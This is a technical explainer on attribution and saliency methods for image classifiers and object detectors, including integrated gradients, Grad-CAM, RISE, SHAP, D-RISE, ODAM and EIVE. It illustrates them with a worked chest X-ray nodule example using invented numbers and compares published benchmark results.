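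The values for all pixels add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score, apart from an error caused by using a limited number of steps. If the black baseline image scores 0.03 for "nodule present" and the X-ray scores 0.93, the X-ray's pixel values should add up to 0.90. A total of 0.81 would be 10% too low, and the supplier should use more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the difference in scores. Logging the total lets a reviewer check the calculation, but not whether the baseline was a sensible choice.

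The baseline matters because the formula gives zero to any pixel that has the same brightness in both images. In the earlier variation on the X-ray case, the model reacted to a white metal letter. With a white baseline, the letter's pixels would get a value of zero. A black baseline would reveal the letter but hide black areas, such as the air around a collapsed lung, which a model would need to detect that condition.

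Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They prefer a black image to random noise because it can give cleaner maps. But no image can score near zero for both labels of the X-ray tool, because the two scores add up to 1. If the black image and a healthy patient's X-ray both score 0.97 for "no nodule", the values for that patient add up to zero. The map would show only how positive and negative influences cancelled out, which poorly explains why the tool found no nodule.

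*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several baselines for image classifiers and notes that each makes its own assumptions. The Expected Gradients method avoids choosing a single baseline by using many training images as baselines. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), however, this method often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

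Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients don't settle the matter either, because they concern how to divide the score once someone has chosen a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties that a good method should have, such as giving the same explanation for two networks that always produce the same outputs. They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove revised versions.

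The signs of the values are worth keeping. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them, and concluded that the network relied on the edges. A map of absolute values would have highlighted the lesion without showing this difference.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Pixel-level maps often look noisy, and maps for different labels can be hard to tell apart. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore use a late stage of the network. Their method was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each responds to a certain visual pattern, and a high number in a cell, called an activation, means that the pattern is strong in that area. Grad-CAM combines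 the feature maps as follows:

1. Run the model and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Calculate the gradient of the label's logit with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map to get its weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

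As a formula, with A_k for feature map k:

Grad-CAM(cell) = max(0, sum over k of weight_k × A_k(cell))

This takes one forward run and part of a backward run. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for VGG, an older standard network. If an X-ray shows an area 40 cm wide, each cell is nearly 3 cm wide, much wider than a small nodule. The smooth shapes on the screen come from enlarging the grid. Selvaraju and colleagues found that earlier layers separate the labels less well, so the record should name the layer.

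The averaging in step 3 can put the highest value in the wrong place. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave this step out and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM(cell) = sum over k of gradient_k(cell) × A_k(cell)

The table compares the two methods on a single invented 2 by 2 feature map. The average gradient is (6 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 1.25.

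| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM (activation × 1.25) | HiResCAM (activation × gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 6 | 1.25 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | −1 | 3.75 | −3 |

Suppose the network ends in one fully connected layer, so the logit is a weighted sum of all cells plus a constant. The gradients are then the weights, and the logit is 6 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 3, plus the constant. The top left cell raised the logit by 6 and the bottom right cell lowered it by 3, as HiResCAM shows. But Grad-CAM's hottest cell is the one that lowered the logit. Replacing negative totals with zero does not fix this, because Grad-CAM has already turned the −3 into a positive number.

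Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which this matters. For two lung findings, Grad-CAM made it seem that the model had relied on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Grad-CAM's maps can still look better. When online workers compared maps for photographs of dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's map to be more focused on the dog in 53% of answers and HiResCAM's in 26%.

The two methods produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer of ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet, three common designs. These networks average each feature map into a single number before the last layer, so all cells of a feature map have the same gradient. Draelos and Carin therefore had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare the methods on photographs.

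For networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG, neither method is guaranteed to highlight only relevant places. A supplier therefore has to know which layers the network ends with before choosing between the two methods. Even when HiResCAM is exact, it is exact only for the cells of the last convolutional layer. Each cell can depend on a wide area of the image, so the highlighted pixels show only an approximate location.

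### Masking with RISE

If the X-ray tool runs on the supplier's server, the hospital may only be able to send images and receive scores. Masking methods work under these conditions. One of them is RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe in these steps:

1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell at random to 1 (visible) or 0 (covered), with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with soft transitions between cells, and cut out a piece of the right size at a random position. This piece is the mask.
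3. Multiply the image by the mask, which turns the covered parts black, and record the model's score for the result.
4. Repeat this with thousands of masks.
5. For each pixel, multiply its visibility in each mask by the score for that mask, add up the products, and divide by the number of masks times the average visibility.

With N for the number of masks:

importance of a pixel = sum over masks of (score × visibility of the pixel) / (N × average visibility)

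*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many such methods within one framework, more simply interprets the value as the average score when the pixel is visible, apart from the soft transitions. The table illustrates this with the score for each combination of metal letter and suspicious spot. All the scores are invented, and the last one is new.

| Letter | Spot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.93 |
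| Visible | Covered | 0.91 |
| Covered | Visible | 0.30 |
| Covered | Covered | 0.28 |

If each combination occurs equally often, the letter gets (0.93 + 0.91) / 2 = 0.92 and the spot gets (0.93 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.615. A region with no influence would get 0.605, the average of all four scores, so the spot has very little influence. RISE values therefore have no natural zero, and only the differences between regions matter. The record should include the numbers behind the colours so that readers can compare regions.

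Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. At 20 milliseconds per run, 8,000 masks would take 160 seconds. They chose a coarse grid because covering single pixels at random can change the score erratically and would require many more masks. Even a 7 by 7 grid has about 563 trillion possible patterns. A few thousand masks are a small sample of these, so a second run gives a slightly different map unless it uses the same random seed. Petsiuk and colleagues also report that some maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size.

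### LIME and SHAP

LIME also covers random parts of the image, but it differs from RISE in the shape of the parts and in the calculation. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to masked images that are closer to the original:

score ≈ w_0 + w_1 × z_1 + ... + w_n × z_n

Here z is 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a covered one, and each w is the importance of a patch. In the letter example, the formula 0.28 + 0.63 × letter + 0.02 × spot reproduces all four scores exactly. LIME gives the spot an importance of 0.02, which is easier to interpret than RISE's 0.615.

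Real models rarely fit such a formula exactly. If one patch includes both the letter and part of the shoulder, LIME cannot separate them. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews which found that the result can depend strongly on how patches are covered, how closeness is defined and which type of formula is used. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000 masked images per explanation when they compared LIME with RISE.

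SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the regions of a fully covered image are uncovered one at a time, a region's value is the change in the score when it appears, averaged over all possible orders. The letter adds 0.63 whether it appears before or after the spot, so its value is 0.63. The spot's value is 0.02. The two values add up to 0.65, the difference between the scores of the full image (0.93) and the covered one (0.28).

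Fifty regions have more than a thousand trillion combinations, so software has to use a sample. A common version fits the same kind of formula as LIME, but weights the sampled combinations so that the results approximate Shapley values.

SHAP and integrated gradients both divide the difference between two scores among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. The baseline is 0 for both inputs, and the actual values are 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half, because the output rises only once both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

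Masking has its own version of the baseline problem, because something has to fill the covered area. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, describe three options:

- A fixed value such as black is simple, but it may create images unlike any in the training data.
- Random content from other images can produce impossible combinations, such as half of one patient's rib next to another's lung.
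- Content that fits the visible part keeps the image realistic, but the software needs a good model of what X-rays look like.

Some newer methods search for a small set of regions that is enough to produce the result. A greedy search adds whichever region raises the score most at each step. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 64 + 63 + ... + 1 = 2,080 model runs, and the search can miss two regions that matter only in combination. TRACE, which Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, instead tries random sets of a fixed size, keeps the best ones, and draws new sets that favour their regions. It returns the best set it has tried, though a better one may exist.

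### Vision transformers and attention

A vision transformer divides the image into patches, often in a 14 by 14 grid, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others. Attention weights, which add up to 1, set how much it takes from each. Many vision transformers also have an extra token that collects information from the patches, and the last layer calculates the logits from it.

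Grad-CAM can't be applied to this design without changes, because the logits come from the extra token, not a grid of cells. It can be used with some transformers, though. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) applies it to Swin, a transformer that keeps its information in grids. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so the last grid had just 2 by 2 cells and the maps were very coarse.

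Attention weights alone do not explain a classification, though they are easy to map because the model has already calculated them. A weight shows how much information a token took from a patch, but not whether that information raised or lowered the score. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.6 and content that changes the logit by −1 per unit of weight, while another has a weight of 0.2 and content that changes it by +4 per unit. The first contributes −0.6 and the second +0.8, but an attention map would highlight the first. The map would also be the same for "nodule present" and "no nodule", because attention weights do not depend on the label being explained.

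Information also moves through parts of the network other than attention, and in later layers the token for one patch already contains information from many others. Attention rollout is meant to track this mixing by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, write that rollout often makes all patches look about equally important.

Their alternative, BiCAM, combines the attention weights with the content of each patch and the gradient for the chosen label:

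importance of a patch = sum over layers and attention heads of attention weight × (content · gradient)

Attention heads are parallel sets of attention weights within a layer. The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding the products. BiCAM keeps negative values, so a map for "elephant" can show a zebra in the same picture as evidence against that label. BiCAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

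The map depends on which layers are used and on the temperature. Su and Luo use the last 8 of 12 layers and a temperature of 2, which makes the attention weights more even than those the model used. On a set of everyday photographs, these settings gave the best overlap with the outlines of the objects, with an IoU of 0.37, compared with 0.28 for all 12 layers. But their measure of fidelity was slightly better with all 12 layers (0.475 against 0.463) or with a temperature of 3 (0.490).

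Rollout does not always do badly. Jia and colleagues ran a fidelity test on images of semiconductor wafers, covering parts of each image. A small vision transformer with rollout did better than three other networks with Grad-CAM when the covered areas were filled with zeros, but the order reversed when they were filled with blur.

### Conformal explainers

A saliency map ranks pixels but does not show how many of them are enough for the decision. Alkhatib and Lowry's conformal explainers turn a map into a region that should preserve the model's label at a chosen rate. They use the same idea as conformal label sets. For a rate of 90%, the steps are:

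1. Take 99 X-rays that played no part in training and calculate a saliency map for each. The true labels are not needed.
2. For each X-ray, find the highest limit at which the model still gives its original label when it receives only the pixels with at least that importance. A fixed value fills the rest.
3. Sort the 99 limits from large to small and take the 90th.
4. For a new X-ray, keep every pixel whose importance is at least as high as this limit.

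The formula printed in the paper would select the 89th limit here, which gives 89%. The difference becomes negligible with more images.

Keeping single pixels can leave a scattered pattern, so Alkhatib and Lowry also offer a version that keeps whole superpixels. Another version rescales each map first, because importance values can be much larger in one image than in another. The fixed fill value was zero after normalisation, which is the average brightness of the training images, not black.

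As with conformal label sets, the rate is only an average, and a new scanner can invalidate it. It also depends on the label staying the same when more pixels become visible, which is not always the case with a neural network. The supplier can check this for each X-ray by running the model once on the kept region and logging the result.

The method preserves the label but not the score. A region that scores 0.51 for "nodule present" would pass, although the full image scored 0.93. For a negative result, the region may be nearly empty, because a plain grey image might receive the label "no nodule". A useless saliency map can also reach 90% if the method keeps almost the whole image. The record should therefore include the region's size and score. In tests on six image datasets, the regions were smallest and most reliable with FastSHAP, which uses a separate network to estimate SHAP values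 quickly.

### Similar images, counterfactual images and written reasons

Some explanations show the training images most similar to the new X-ray instead of a map. Software compares the numbers in one of the network's last layers and picks the closest matches. These are meant to be images that the model represents in a similar way, but the software doesn't show what they have in common or whether they caused the decision. If the model reacts to the metal letter, all the matches may contain that letter while the radiologist compares the lungs. Prototype models, which Mollapour and colleagues mention, use such comparisons to calculate the prediction itself.

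A counterfactual image is an altered version of the original that the model labels differently, for example the same X-ray without the spot. The claim is that this change would have been enough to change the decision, and anyone with access to the model can test it by running the model on the altered image. But many other changes might also have been enough, including some too small for a person to notice. A second program usually makes the alteration and may change more than intended. If it removes the spot and also blurs a letter printed on the X-ray, we cannot tell from the new label which change mattered.

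Written reasons are becoming more common because multimodal models can take in images and produce text. Some detectors of AI-generated images use such a model to give both a verdict and a reason, such as "the shadows fall in different directions". A person can check the shadows by looking at the picture. It is harder to check whether the shadows led to the verdict, because the model may have reacted to invisible traces of the software that made the image. One test is to correct the shadows and run the detector again.

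If a separate model writes the reasons, they are even less closely connected to the decision. Petsiuk and colleagues warned in 2018 that models trained on human explanations do not produce faithful explanations. Such a model could accurately describe the spot on the X-ray even though the classifier had reacted to the letter.

Even when one model produces both the answer and the reason, the text does not reveal what the model relied on. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing answers back to parts of the image and words of the prompt. In one example, the important evidence was a police officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct influence alone, but second when its influence through the words the model had written along the way was also counted.

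Yuan and colleagues also estimate how much an answer depends on the image. They measure how far the logarithm of the answer's probability falls when they blank out the image, the prompt or both. For example, if the falls were 2, 6 and 7 respectively, the image's part would be (2 + 7 − 6) / 2 = 1.5 and the prompt's part would be (6 + 7 − 2) / 2 = 5.5, so the image would account for about 21% of the total. If someone asks a detector "Why is this image fake?", a low share for the image would suggest that the answer depended more on the prompt than on the image.

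### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on access to the weights and then on the design of the network. For a ResNet, Grad-CAM is quick, and HiResCAM has no advantage over it at the last layer. A hospital without the weights can use RISE, or LIME if an explanation based on large regions is detailed enough. If a decision is disputed, it makes sense to use both a gradient-based method and a masking method, since they can fail in different ways.

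Every explanation needs the model identifier, the label and the logit or score it explains, the version of the explanation software, and the original values with their signs. The table lists the additional settings for each method.

| Method | When to choose it | Access | Cost per image | Further settings to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Quick checks during development | Weights | One forward and one backward run | Whether the software multiplies by brightness; how it combines colours |
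| Integrated gradients | Fine detail, with values that add up | Weights | 20 to 300 forward and backward runs | Baseline and its score; number of steps; total of the values |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional networks that average their feature maps before the last layer | Weights, feature maps | One forward and part of a backward run | Layer; treatment of negative values |
| HiResCAM | Convolutional networks with one fully connected layer at the end and no averaging | Weights, feature maps | As for Grad-CAM | Layer; treatment of negative values |
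| RISE | No access to the weights | Scores | Thousands of runs | Grid; share of visible cells; number of masks; fill; random seed |
| LIME | No access to the weights, and large regions are enough | Scores | About 1,000 runs | Superpixels; fill; number of samples; definition of closeness; random seed |
| SHAP | Contributions of regions that add up | Scores | Often hundreds or thousands of runs | Regions; fill; number of samples; random seed |
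| BiCAM | Vision transformers, including evidence against a label | Weights, attention | One forward and one backward run | Layers; temperature |
| Conformal explainer | A region that preserves the label at a stated rate | As for the map it uses | Cost of the map, plus one run as a check | Map method; rate; limit; calibration images; fill; size and score of the region |
| Similar training images | Comparison with known cases | Internal values, training images | One run and a search | Layer; measure of similarity; version of the image collection |
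| Counterfactual image | Testing whether a particular change alters the label | Scores, a program that edits images | One run per altered image | Altered image and its score; version of the editing program |
| Written reason | Observations that a person can check in the image | Text output of a multimodal model | One generated answer | Identifier of the model that wrote it; exact prompt; full text; sampling settings |

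## Explaining one detected object

Suppose an X-ray shows two spots and the tool draws a box around each. The radiologist accepts the left box but doubts the right one, so she needs a map for the right box alone. A map for the classifier can't help her, because "nodule present" has one score for the whole image and both spots may contribute to it. The right box has a label, a position and a score, each of which may depend on different pixels.

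Methods for classifiers do not transfer easily to this task. Petsiuk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the class scores of single boxes from YOLOv3, a widely used detector, and the maps highlighted all objects of similar classes. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) shows the same problem in a map that should explain one person but highlights every person in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each feature map, which discards their locations. Masking methods such as RISE have a different problem. A classifier returns a score for "nodule present" however much of the image is covered, but a detector returns a new list of boxes for each masked image, without indicating which one corresponds to the original box.

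### Masking the image with D-RISE

D-RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues developed, solves this by comparing every new box with the one to be explained:

1. Choose the target, which is a box with its label.
2. Create random masks as in RISE, usually 5,000 from a grid of 16 by 16 cells.
3. Run the detector on each masked image and collect the boxes it proposes.
4. Calculate how similar each proposal is to the target, and take the highest similarity as the score of that run.
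5. Multiply each mask by the score of its run and add up the results, so that pixels score highly if the target tends to survive when they are visible.

The similarity is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

similarity = IoU × class similarity × objectness

Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that don't output it, such as Faster R-CNN. Class similarity is the cosine similarity between two lists of class scores, which is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and 0 if no class has a nonzero score in both lists.

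Suppose the tool's detector could label a box "nodule" or "scar", and the target is box A with the label "nodule" (all numbers are invented). Under one mask, the detector proposes a box where candidate B lay. This box has an IoU of 0.6 with A and class scores of 0.75 for "nodule" and 0.25 for "scar", so the class similarity is 0.75 / √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.95. With an objectness of 0.8, the overall similarity is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.456. If no other proposal has a higher similarity, this run's score is 0.456.

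If "nodule" is the detector's only class, the cosine used for class similarity is always 1, because each list contains a single positive number. If the detector also has no objectness score, the map reflects only the position of the box. A supplier can avoid this by replacing the cosine with the box's class score.

If each run takes 20 milliseconds, 5,000 masks take 100 seconds. Petsiuk and colleagues measured about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics processor. The same runs can explain every box in the image, because only the comparison in step 4 differs between boxes.

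The grid limits the detail, as it does with Grad-CAM. On an X-ray 40 cm wide, each cell is 2.5 cm wide. A finer grid gives more speckled maps unless the number of masks also rises. Zhao and Chan found that a 16 by 16 grid suited a baseball bat better than a person, so no single grid size is right for all objects in a picture.

Researchers usually compare such maps by their insertion and deletion scores. The insertion score is the average detection result as pixels are added, from most to least important, so higher is better. The deletion score is the average as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better. For YOLOv3 on COCO, D-RISE had an insertion score of 0.562, compared with 0.456 for plain gradients and 0.405 for Grad-CAM. Its deletion score of 0.044 was only slightly better than the 0.046 for plain gradients, while Grad-CAM's was 0.076.

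### Context outside the box

D-RISE maps often highlighted areas outside the box, such as ski poles when the detector found skis. Petsiuk and colleagues aligned and averaged the maps for all detected sinks, and found high values in the area above the sink. They realised that the detector was using the tap to find sinks, and that the annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. A supplier could average the maps of all nodule boxes in the same way. A bright area at a fixed distance from the nodules would be a reason to look for something like the metal letter.

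They also planted a false clue to check whether the maps would reveal it. They trained YOLOv3 on images in which a blue dot marked the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot to other places, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in the background, and the map highlighted the dot. When they moved it inside the box, the predicted box became narrower. This test is stronger evidence for D-RISE than the tap, because the experimenters knew the cause beforehand, although a blue dot is easier to find than most flaws in real training data.

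When a detector gets a box wrong, one map can explain the detector's box and another can explain the correct box, which a person supplies. The difference between the two maps can be more informative than either map alone. In one example, the difference showed that the handle of an umbrella had made the box too long. In another, it suggested that the surroundings of a television had led the detector to call it a microwave.

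### Gradients for a single box

With access to the weights, a supplier can avoid thousands of runs. Zhao and Chan's method, ODAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell, much as HiResCAM does, and so keeps the information about place that Grad-CAM loses:

ODAM(cell) = max(0, sum over k of smoothed gradient_k(cell) × A_k(cell))

ODAM computes the gradient of one predicted number for one box, such as its class score or the position of its left border. Because gradients at single cells are noisy, it smooths them over neighbouring cells, using a width that depends on the object's size.

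Zhao and Chan report that ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per box on the FCOS detector, compared with about three minutes for D-RISE with 5,000 masks. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, measured 0.17 to 0.25 seconds for ODAM on five other detectors. Even at these slower speeds, a hospital could store a map for every box.

In crowded scenes, an ODAM map can spread onto neighbouring objects. Zhao and Chan offer an extra training step that penalises a detector when its maps for different objects overlap. This produces a new model, which needs its own identifier and tests. ODAM also explains only the numbers the network predicted for a box. If duplicate removal deleted a better box, the ODAM map of the remaining box will not show that.

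Spatially sensitive Grad-CAM changes Grad-CAM less than ODAM does. It keeps the average weight for each feature map but also multiplies by a map of gradient strength, so that objects far from the chosen box contribute less to the heatmap. It needs the same access to the model as ODAM and a similar amount of computation.

### Searching for a small set of regions

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, look for a few regions that are enough for the detection and without which it fails. Their method divides the image into 100 superpixels and gives any set of them two scores:

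clue score = highest value of (IoU with the target × class score) when only the set is visible

collaboration score = 1 − highest value of (IoU with the target × class score) when the set is covered

Suppose only the suspicious spot is visible, and the detector's best box has an IoU of 0.8 with box A and a class score of 0.7. The clue score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With the spot covered, the best remaining box has an IoU of 0.3 and a class score of 0.2, so the collaboration score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94, and the total is 1.50. A greedy search on this total ranks all 100 regions. The collaboration score helps mainly at the start, when one visible region is too little for the detector to find anything.

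Ranking 100 regions requires testing 5,050 sets. Each set needs one run with it visible and one with it covered, which makes 10,100 runs. At 20 milliseconds per run, explaining a single box takes 202 seconds, and a second box needs a new search. The method works without access to the model's weights but requires the low-scoring boxes. If a supplier's server returns only boxes scoring above 0.50, most small sets will get a clue score of zero, and the search will have little basis for choosing between them.

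Chen and colleagues argue that the search is guaranteed to come close to the best possible set. Their proof assumes diminishing returns, which means that a region adds less when the set already contains more regions. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total can't behave this way, except in the trivial case where each region always adds the same amount. Because the two scores mirror each other, a region adds as much when it comes first as when it comes last, so if its contribution shrinks in between, it must also grow again. The search may still work well, but the evidence has to come from tests.

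PhaseWin is a faster version of the search. At the start of each phase, it scores all remaining regions once and accepts the best. It then rescores only a shortlist of regions that came close to the best one, drops the weakest regions, and leaves the others for the next phase. The table gives Gu and colleagues' results for objects in COCO that the open-vocabulary model Grounding DINO detected correctly.

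| Method | Access | Runs per explanation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Weights, feature maps | One forward and part of a backward run | 0.244 | 0.153 |
| Spatially sensitive Grad-CAM (later "++" version) | Weights, feature maps | As for Grad-CAM | 0.211 | 0.178 |
| ODAM | Weights, feature maps | As for Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.052 |
| D-RISE | Boxes and scores | 5,000 for all boxes in the image | 0.441 | 0.040 |
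| Visual Precision Search, 100 regions | Boxes and scores, including low ones | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.038 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | Boxes and scores, including low ones | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | Boxes and scores, including low ones | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 |

With 50 regions, PhaseWin had a better insertion score than D-RISE after about a ninth of the runs. The saving in runs disappears for an image with ten boxes, because PhaseWin has to search separately for each. How many runs PhaseWin saves over the full search depends on the detector. For Florence-2, a multimodal model that writes its boxes as text, PhaseWin needed 2,184 runs, compared with 2,548 for the full search.

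The search methods have a built-in advantage in this comparison because they choose regions by almost the same quantity that the insertion and deletion scores measure. Two of PhaseWin's developers also worked on Visual Precision Search. D-RISE and the search methods have nearly equal deletion scores, so the evidence in favor of the search methods comes mostly from their insertion scores.

The gradient methods may not score as low on an X-ray detector. Chen and colleagues suspect that gradients lose spatial information in Grounding DINO because the network mixes image and text information. Spatially sensitive Grad-CAM did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM on COCO, but better on a dataset in which a phrase describes one object (an insertion score of 0.411 against 0.375).

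### Attention in transformer detectors

Detectors of the DETR family already calculate something that resembles a map for each box. They use object queries, which are lists of numbers that each produce one possible box. In every layer of the detector's last part, the decoder, each query has attention weights for the places in the image. Xiang and colleagues' method, EIVE, turns these weights into an explanation:

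1. In the last layer, find the query whose prediction best matches the target, by class score × IoU.
2. Follow this query through all the decoder's layers, usually six, and make a map of its attention weights in each.
3. Give each layer a weight that depends on how well the query's prediction matched the target at that stage.
4. Combine the maps in a way that favours places with high values in several layers.

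Step 4 multiplies the ordinary average of the maps by their geometric average and takes the square root. With two equally weighted layers, a place with values of 0.4 and 0.4 gets 0.4. A place with 0.8 and 0 has the same ordinary average, but its geometric average is zero, so it gets almost nothing.

EIVE requires access to the attention weights, but not gradients or further runs of the detector. It works with already trained detectors, though only those in the DETR family, because it follows object queries, which Faster R-CNN does not have. The table shows Xiang and colleagues' results for Deformable DETR on COCO, with separate scores for class and box position.

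| Method | Insertion, class | Deletion, class | Insertion, IoU | Deletion, IoU | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.273 | 0.332 | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.23 |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | 0.270 | 0.320 | 0.275 | 0.164 | 42 |
| Visual Precision Search, 50 regions | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.255 | 0.153 | 111 |
| EIVE | 0.387 | 0.321 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.08 |

EIVE had the best insertion scores, while Visual Precision Search did slightly better on deletion. D-RISE and Visual Precision Search ran with fewer masks and regions than their developers normally use. The scores cannot be compared with those for Grounding DINO because the detectors and calculations differ.

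Attention maps have the same limitation for detectors as for classifiers, because an attention weight does not show whether the attended information raised or lowered a score. When DETR labelled a person in bed as "bed", its attention had spread to the pillow and the quilt. Xiang and colleagues conclude that these objects caused the error. Covering the pillow and running DETR again could test this.

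Developers can also train a detector to produce more concentrated maps. Xiang and colleagues add a penalty when a query's attention lies far outside the true box. In one comparison with Deformable DETR, the share of the map inside the box rose from 79% to 94%, and the detector's average precision rose from 0.382 to 0.396. The larger share inside the box is weak evidence of fidelity, because the training directly rewarded it. The insertion score for the class also rose, from 0.327 to 0.357, which is better evidence that the attention had become more informative. But the penalty could discourage a detector from using helpful context such as the tap, and, like ODAM's extra training step, it produces a new model.

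### Missed objects

D-RISE can explain an object that the detector missed, because the target doesn't have to come from the detector's output. If a radiologist finds a nodule that the detector missed, she can draw a box around it and use that as the target. The map then shows which parts of the image bring the detector's proposals closest to her box.

Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They suggest that such a map means the detector has learned to recognise the object but discards it in a later step, such as duplicate removal. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the detector has probably never learned the necessary features. Neither conclusion is certain, but stored proposals can sometimes confirm or refute it directly. Candidate C scored below the threshold, and the remaining question is why its score was so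 low.

Gradient methods have nothing to calculate gradients from if no proposal covers the object. If a weak proposal such as C exists, they can use it, but the result may be poor. Gu and colleagues tested explanation methods on objects in COCO that Grounding DINO had missed. They gave the detector only a limited part of the image, selected using each method's map, and counted how often it then found the object. It found 14% of the objects with ODAM, 27% with D-RISE, 41% with Visual Precision Search and 44% with PhaseWin.

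These successes suggest that something in the covered area had kept the detector from finding the object. For a missed nodule, a developer could then check whether a rib or a cable was responsible. But a single success may be a coincidence, because the search uses the correct box and label and tries thousands of altered images.

Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, use the detector's first stage instead. For ultrasound images in which the detector reported no nodule, they count how many of the boxes proposed by this stage cover each pixel and map the counts. In their examples, the boxes gathered around the border of the image, both when there was no nodule and when the detector had missed one. Such a map can show that the detector proposed few boxes near a nodule, but not why, and it would not warn a doctor that a nodule is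 there.

### Separate maps for class and position

A single map can hide the difference between pixels that determine the label and pixels that determine the box's borders. Suppose the spot in the X-ray has a dense centre and its right edge lies against a rib. The table uses invented numbers to show how box A changes when a mask covers each part.

| Covered part | Score for "nodule" | IoU with box A | Score × IoU |
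|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Centre of the spot | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Right edge | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Covering the centre lowers the product by 0.50 and covering the edge lowers it by 0.45, so a combined map would show both parts in almost the same colour. But the centre affects almost only the label, and the edge almost only the position. The centre is therefore the part to check if the radiologist doubts that the spot is a nodule, while the edge and the rib matter more to a surgeon who needs its exact width.

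Results on real photographs also differ between class and position. Xiang and colleagues found that with DINO, another detector of the DETR family, ODAM and Visual Precision Search had nearly equal insertion scores for the class (0.278 and 0.281), but ODAM scored clearly higher for position (0.378 against 0.287). A map that scores well for the class therefore may not explain the box's position.

ODAM can produce a map for the class score and one for each of the box's four borders. For FCOS, a larger border value means a larger box, and ODAM replaces negative totals with zero, so the border maps show what pushed a border outwards but not what held it back. EIVE can't explain the label and the position separately, because both come from the same query with the same attention weights.

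As Zhao and Chan point out, D-RISE gives only one overall map, but its runs contain enough information for two. For each mask, the software can find the most similar proposal as usual and store its class score and IoU separately. Weighting the masks by the class scores gives a map for the label, and weighting them by the IoUs gives one for the position. Both values must come from the same proposal, because the highest class score in a run might belong to the other nodule.

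The two maps need separate entries in the record. The table shows them for box A, assuming that the supplier uses D-RISE.

| Field | Map for the label | Map for the position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Box A, (10,10) to (50,50), "nodule" | The same |
| Origin of the target | Detector, after removal of duplicates | The same |
| Number explained | Class score | IoU with box A |
| Value for the full image | 0.88 | 1.00 |
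| How the software matched boxes | Highest IoU × class score; lowest score of the boxes it considered | The same |
| Masks | Number, grid, share of visible cells, fill, random seed | The same |
| Map | Original values, or a link to them | Original values, or a link to them |

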